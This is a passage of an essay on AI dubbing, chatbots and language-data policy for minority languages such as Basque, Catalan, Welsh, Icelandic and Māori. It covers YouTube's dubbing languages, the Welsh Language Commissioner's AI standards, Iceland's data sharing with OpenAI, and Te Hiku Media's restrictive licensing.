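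Translating Goiena's programmes out of Basque seems less harmful than the altered competition equation suggests, where translation out of a small language was the worst case. Immigrants who never watched Goiena were not learning Basque from it, and those who watch with a translation still hear Basque as they read. A resident from Morocco might pick up a few words and recognise the mayor's name, but she might also conclude that she can get by in Debagoiena without Basque. Nobody has asked viewers about either possibility.

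### The languages that streaming companies chose

In March 2025 Amazon started using AI to dub 12 licensed films and series on Prime Video, including *El Cid: La Leyenda*, into English and Latin American Spanish only. It included only titles that had no dub already, and localisation professionals worked with the system to check quality. Prime Video had over 200 million customers, and a dub into English or Spanish could reach a large share of them. If companies choose languages by audience size, Basque will be among the last they dub into.

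YouTube's automatic dubbing is far larger. According to Google's *Use automatic dubbing*, a help page for video makers, YouTube can dub English videos into 20 languages. It can also dub videos from 28 other languages, but 24 of them only into English. Swahili videos, for example, can be dubbed into English, but YouTube dubs nothing into Swahili. The page lists no dubbing into or from Basque, Catalan, Galician, Welsh, Icelandic or Māori.

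Leaving a language out of AI dubbing can affect the people who speak it. For example, a child in Bilbao might follow an American who makes videos about trains. Until recently she heard them in English, but now she can hear them in Spanish, which makes Spanish more useful to her and does nothing for Basque. People who make videos in Basque also have a new reason to switch to Spanish, because YouTube can dub Spanish videos into English, Portuguese and Arabic for free but will not dub Basque ones.

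YouTube turns dubbing on by default for eligible channels. Video makers can change a setting to review dubs before publication, and they can delete a bad dub but not edit it. YouTube reports in *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing* that an average of more than 6 million viewers a day watched at least ten minutes of dubbed video in December 2025. This suggests that many people tolerate or like AI dubbing, though some of these viewers may have left on whatever soundtrack YouTube played. The figure isn't broken down by language.

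### Who loses work

There seem to be no public figures on how AI dubbing has affected voice actors in minority languages. Amazon limited its pilot to titles that nobody would otherwise have dubbed, and Telefónica said much the same about old cartoons. If they are right, no actor lost a part in those titles. The risk is that a broadcaster that pays for human dubbing in Basque will later see that the cheaper AI version does well enough. Dubbing into Basque depends on a few public clients, so one change of policy could end most of the work.

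Imitating the original actor's voice makes this worse, particularly for Basque speakers. In ordinary dubbing, a Basque actor voices the part, but the Basque version in the 2023 trial used a clone of the main character's voice from the Spanish original. Since 2023, voice actors' associations in Spain have been asking for contract clauses that stop studios from using recordings to train AI. Such clauses protect the actors whose voices are copied, but not the Basque actors who are not hired as a result.

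### Catalan in chatbots and on screens

Chatbots support Catalan much better than automatic dubbing does. *Català digital* (2026), by Accent Obert, the foundation that manages the .cat internet domain, examined the 12 main commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. It reports that all 12 could hold a written conversation in Catalan, although only four listed it as a supported language. Three could hold a spoken conversation. Accent Obert also counted automatic dubbing for on-demand video among the fragile areas, according to Catalan News' *Content in Catalan booms on social media but AI poses new challenges* (2026).

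The difference probably arises because a company has to choose to add a language to a dubbing service, since each one needs its own speech recognition and voice. A chatbot learns Catalan from the mixture of text in its training data, whether or not anyone planned it. Campaigners can sometimes persuade dubbing companies to add a language. In 2023 the organisation Plataforma per la Llengua got EzDubs, a web application that dubs live and recorded video, to include Catalan, according to Unilateral's *El català s'incorpora a EzDubs, una aplicació web de doblatge automàtic* (2023).

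Accent Obert also counted nearly 29,000 film and series titles, including individual episodes, with a Catalan soundtrack or subtitles. Only 6,800 of them were in circulation, either in cinemas or on demand. Putting old human dubs back online might therefore be quicker than making new ones with AI.

Technology companies judge demand for a language partly from people's device settings. Accent Obert estimates that only about one in five computers, phones and tablets in the Catalan-speaking parts of Spain has Catalan as its preferred language, well below the share of people who use Catalan. Many owners have probably never changed the language their device came with. Accent Obert and its partners now run a campaign to get people to change it, as a way to influence technology companies.

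Accent Obert warns of the same friction that Chang described for Hakka. It offers no measurements, and says there is no systematic way to track where people use Catalan with AI or how good the Catalan is. It is now building a set of more than 20 indicators. It also proposes giving chatbots the exams that Catalan-speaking citizens take, such as the university entrance exam and the driving theory test. Comparing a chatbot's scores in Catalan and Spanish would be a good test of whether the friction has a real cause, since a lower score in Catalan would mean that Catalan speakers get worse help. The exams would not measure whether a chatbot agrees with Catalan speakers' views.

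### The Welsh rules on AI

In Wales the law requires public bodies to treat Welsh no less favourably than English, and more than 130 organisations must meet detailed standards on how they do so. The Welsh Language Commissioner's *Artificial Intelligence and the Welsh language* (2025) explains how the Commissioner will apply those standards to AI. It was launched on 7 August 2025, according to Business Wales' *Managing AI within Welsh language standards* (2025).

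The Commissioner tells organisations to test an AI system in Welsh before they use it with the public, and to have competent Welsh speakers review what it produces. The Commissioner also gives examples of uses that are likely to break the standards:

| Kind of duty | Uses of AI that would probably break it |
|---|---|
| Services to the public | Publishing machine translations of documents without human review; a chatbot that works only in English; a voice system that works well only in English |
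| Policy making | Analysis or predictions that ignore the effect on Welsh |
| Running the organisation | Shortlisting job applicants with a system that has learned old biases; AI training for staff with no Welsh version; managing performance without regard to use of Welsh |
| Record keeping | Records that don't show which language a person used |

Some of these failures result from suppliers' choices. The Commissioner considers many current models able to handle Welsh to a high standard, but found that companies sometimes disable Welsh support. Some chatbots on WhatsApp answer in Welsh and then say they don't support the language. The legal duty applies to a council that buys such a product, but not to the company that made it.

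Under the policy, reviewers should check that AI-written content is grammatically correct and that it reflects the "lived experiences, values, and cultural context of Welsh speakers". Few regulators have addressed values so directly. However, the Commissioner doesn't explain how to test for this, and doesn't define correct and natural Welsh in detail because it varies with context. There is also no survey of Welsh speakers' values to compare the content with, so in practice each Welsh-speaking reviewer will have to use their own judgement.

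Ontario's commissioner for French-language services, Carl Bouchard, thinks a public service should not use AI for minority-language speakers if majority-language speakers get a person, according to *Fainic curtha ag coimisinéirí teanga faoi úsáid na hintleachta saorga*, a report from the Irish-language news site Tuairisc.ie. A Welsh body could follow the Welsh Language Commissioner's advice, with a well-tested chatbot and regular human reviews, and still break this rule if English speakers got a person. But a caller who would otherwise wait 40 minutes for the only staff member who speaks Welsh might prefer the chatbot to waiting or to giving up and speaking English. The rule could therefore deprive some people of a service they would have used in Welsh.

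### A council and its translation tool

One enforcement case involves Vale of Glamorgan Council in south Wales, which launched a digital translation tool for its staff, Cyfieithu Cyflym ("quick translation"), in April 2025. According to the council's *New Translation Tool 'Cyfieithu Cyflym' Now Available for Staff*, only employees with good to fluent Welsh may use the tool, and they must proofread its output. The council's *Cyfieithu Cyflym* describes the tool as quicker and cheaper, without giving figures, and adds that the council consulted the Commissioner's office while developing it.

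In March 2026, after a complaint from a member of the public, the Welsh Language Commissioner found that the council had published flawed Welsh on more than one page of its website and had left some Welsh pages without Welsh menus. The Commissioner ordered the council to review whether it had enough staff to keep both language versions accurate. The council also had to write practical advice on checking text from Cyfieithu Cyflym and list employees fully confident in Welsh who could check that text before publication.

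The published decision leaves open whether the tool or a person made the mistakes. The council's rules already required proofreading, but the Commissioner evidently thought a rule was not enough. An employee who can follow a page of Welsh may not write the language well enough to spot an unnatural phrase. A council in a hurry will also be tempted to shorten the checking.

Most of the other recent decisions had nothing to do with AI. Cardiff Council sent an English-only pension letter to someone who had asked for Welsh, and its registration unit failed to handle a call entirely in Welsh. A member of the public could not pay a speeding fine in Welsh. These were failures of habit and staffing, and decent translation software might have prevented the first. A fair assessment of AI would also compare it with the imperfect service people get now.

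Carmarthenshire has many more Welsh speakers, and its county council's staff guidance, *Machine translation*, is much more cautious. Employees may use machine translation to get the gist of an email or draft an informal reply, but not for letters, posters, websites, minutes or the internal newsletter.

A case study published by the Welsh Language Commissioner describes software that Transport for Wales uses to translate English information from outside sources into Welsh and upload it straight to its website. If nobody reviews the text first, this appears to be a practice the Commissioner now lists as a likely breach. But live travel information is useful for only a few minutes, so it could be out of date by the time someone has reviewed it. A sensible rule would probably treat a platform change differently from a letter about someone's housing.

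The Welsh Language Commissioner has promised periodic audits of AI use, which will cost money. The Welsh Government's draft budget would cut the Commissioner's funding by about 8.5% next year, from £3,511,000 to £3,212,000 (Price, 2026, *Cuts to Welsh Language Commissioner 'go against Plaid manifesto' according to campaigners*).

### Iceland gives its text away

Iceland decided that the best way to protect Icelandic was to make it as easy as possible for foreign companies to use. *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), from the Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, describes the policy. From 2019 the state paid for large collections of Icelandic text, translations and voice recordings, and released them under licences that let anyone use them for free, including commercially. The public donated thousands of hours of speech through a website, with the president as patron.

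In May 2022 Iceland's president and culture minister led a delegation to American technology companies to show them what was available. Afterwards Miðeind, an Icelandic software company, began working with OpenAI. The work started with post-training, in which people wrote example questions and answers in Icelandic for GPT-4. By September 2024 Iceland had made over 4 billion words of text available to OpenAI, which used Icelandic data in GPT-4 Turbo and later models. The ministry, which had an interest in presenting the project as a success, reported that Miðeind's benchmarks showed gradual improvement with each update.

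Iceland's novelists had to be persuaded to contribute, because they worried that people would copy their books and that models would imitate their style. The compromise with the Writers' Union was to break manuscripts into fragments of about 500 words, add the fragments to the collection in random order, and leave out authors' names by default. This protects the authors well and gives a model plenty of good Icelandic sentences, but much less of what a whole story conveys. For example, the fragment in which a character cheats his brother no longer leads to the one in which he regrets it. Shuffled novels therefore seem better suited to teaching a model Icelandic grammar than Icelandic values.

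The ministry was preparing a campaign in which the public would help identify bias and abuse in Icelandic text, because it believed technology companies alone should not make such decisions. It also hoped that AI would one day translate children's videos and games in real time, which would give Icelandic a place in the entertainment that teenagers now associate with English.

In November 2025, Anthropic and Iceland's education ministry announced a national pilot that would give hundreds of teachers access to Claude for preparing lessons. The agreement was about using a model, not mainly about supplying text for one. It brings AI-written Icelandic into schools, where teachers can correct it before pupils see it.

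Wales followed Iceland's example in June 2024, when its government announced a data partnership with OpenAI (Welsh Government, 2024). A later Welsh Government report links this work, at Bangor University, to the Icelandic precedent. In September 2026, the government also agreed to supply data and expertise to the AI firm Cosine for its Lumen model (Stubbs, 2026, *Welsh Government partners with AI firm to advance Welsh-language AI*). Working with more than one company leaves Welsh less dependent on any one of them.

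### Te Hiku Media keeps its recordings

By contrast, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, began using its own archive in 2016 to build speech recognition for Māori, according to WHYY's *How some endangered language speakers get creative with AI for preservation efforts*. The archive holds some 30 years of Māori-language recordings, many of them of older native speakers. Old recordings are hard for speech recognition systems to process because of their accents and uneven quality, so Te Hiku trained its own people to label the sounds and words by hand, taking account of the cultural context.

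WHYY reported that the resulting system was 92% accurate. If that means it transcribed 92 of every 100 words correctly, the transcript of a ten-minute talk of 1,300 words would contain about 100 errors. That is accurate enough for searching an archive, but someone would need to check a transcript before publishing it. The figure also depends on whose speech was in the test. Te Hiku later made Rongo, an app that helps people improve their pronunciation.

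Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, gave WHYY an example of what can happen when outsiders set the standard. He typed a Māori sentence meaning "Men and women hold on to the land" into a popular translation tool and got back "white man, white woman, keep the land". The tool probably mistranslated *mā*, which means "white" but also follows a word when a speaker addresses a group of people. This grammatical error reversed the sentence's political meaning, and so changed the values it expressed.

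Te Hiku also collected new recordings and refused a foreign company's offer to buy speech data. It shares data only under its own licence, based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. Users must respect Māori values, keep to what the speakers agreed to, and return the benefits to Māori. Under *kaitiakitanga*, Te Hiku looks after the recordings on behalf of the people in them and has no right to sell them.

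### Should a community restrict its data?

Critics call what Te Hiku refused *data colonialism*. Companies take a community's language as raw material, often without consent, and sell products made from it, sometimes back to the same people. *Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* (2026) applies this idea to projects for Irish, Māori, Guaraní and Inuktitut, and argues that a revival project needs real control by the community and respect for its ownership of the data. Outsiders collected Indigenous languages for their own purposes long before AI, though individual collectors may have meant well. WHYY notes that Thomas Jefferson had Native American vocabularies collected partly to help with negotiations, and that much of what linguists recorded later was for other scholars.

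The obvious objection to restricting data is that a language with little data gets bad AI. In *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, Pava, Mullaney and colleagues describe a loop in which communities need tools to produce digital text, and developers need that text to build the tools. They estimate that over 6,000 living languages lack proper support on ordinary devices. They don't argue that communities should hand over their data, and they take the distrust of technology companies seriously. But anyone worried about friction could use the loop to argue against restricting data. If the general chatbots on people's phones write poor Māori, a young speaker will use English with them, however good Te Hiku's tools are.

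Restricting an archive does not keep a language out of general models, which weakens the argument. OpenAI's Whisper, a speech recognition system released in 2022, included Māori even though Te Hiku had not supplied its recordings, and people at Te Hiku publicly criticised OpenAI for it. The model learned Māori from whatever other data OpenAI could find, probably less well than it would have from Te Hiku's recordings, and Te Hiku had no say in the result.

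One clear advantage of restricting access to language data is that a community can change its mind. Te Hiku could open its archive next year, whereas Iceland can't take back 4 billion words from models that have already learned from them. That favours caution when nobody knows what companies will do with the data. But waiting also does harm, especially to a language that loses fluent speakers every year.

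The two positions also suit different kinds of data and different speakers. Iceland gave away mostly published text, and its parliament had voted unanimously to act on the language, so someone could plausibly speak for Icelanders. Recordings of named elders are more personal, and some may contain prayers or family history that the elders would never have told a stranger. Not every Māori speaker belongs to Te Hiku, either. When Mager and colleagues asked speakers of Indigenous American languages who should own the data, they found no agreement, and a licence can't settle that question while a community still disagrees about it.

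Some projects need very little data. Jared Coleman, a computer scientist and member of the Big Pine Paiute Tribe in California, found an archive of Owens Valley Paiute that included the voice of his great-great-great-grandfather. The archive was far too small to train a translation system, so Coleman and colleagues worked with native speakers and teachers to build a tool that gives a language model the grammar rules and vocabulary. According to Coleman, the tool doesn't make up translations when it lacks an answer. This is valuable because few people are left who could catch an invented translation. The tool is still at an early stage.

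### Books that nobody checked

Canadian newspapers have reported on beginners' guides to Indigenous languages such as Abenaki, sold through Amazon, that AI seems to have written. Speakers found the books badly wrong. As on the Greenlandic Wikipedia, outsiders published text in a language they could not read, but here they did it to make money from learners.

Learners are poorly placed to spot the errors in such a book. Somebody whose grandparents spoke Abenaki may buy it, practise the phrases and discover the problem only when they meet a speaker, if they ever do. The Welsh rules on human review apply to public bodies, so they wouldn't cover anonymous sellers. It is unclear how many of these books exist or how many people have bought one, but a few reports are enough to show that they are being sold. A tribe or language school could help by publishing a list of books that speakers have checked.

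### Projects without a comparison

Almost every project described here has the backing of a government, a university or an established broadcaster. Languages without such backing are mostly missing, and nobody has announced a dubbing service in Manegacha, for example. Organisations also tend to publicise the launch of a chatbot but not its closure if no one writes to it in Welsh. These case reports will therefore look more hopeful than the average attempt, and much more hopeful than the situation of the average minority language.

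Even successful projects rarely have a comparison case. OpenAI's models improved in most languages between 2023 and 2024, so some of the progress in Icelandic would have happened without the 4 billion words from Reykjavik. A fair test would track Icelandic against a similar language that had no partnership with OpenAI, perhaps Faroese, its closest relative.

Audience figures would not show how dubbing affects the use of a language either, because they do not record what viewers would otherwise have been doing. If 10,000 Basque children watch an automatically dubbed cartoon instead of the Spanish version, they hear more Basque than before. If the cartoon replaces a programme that ETB made in Basque, they hear the same amount, and Basque writers have less work. If it replaces conversations in Basque with their grandmothers, they speak less Basque.

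A broadcaster could learn more by releasing its dubbed cartoons in stages. It could randomly choose half of the Basque Country's towns to get them in the first year, then ask families in both halves what their children watched and record which language the children spoke at play. To study values, it could show parents the original and Basque scripts and ask what each would teach a child. Dubbing has become cheap enough that hiring the interviewers would probably cost more.
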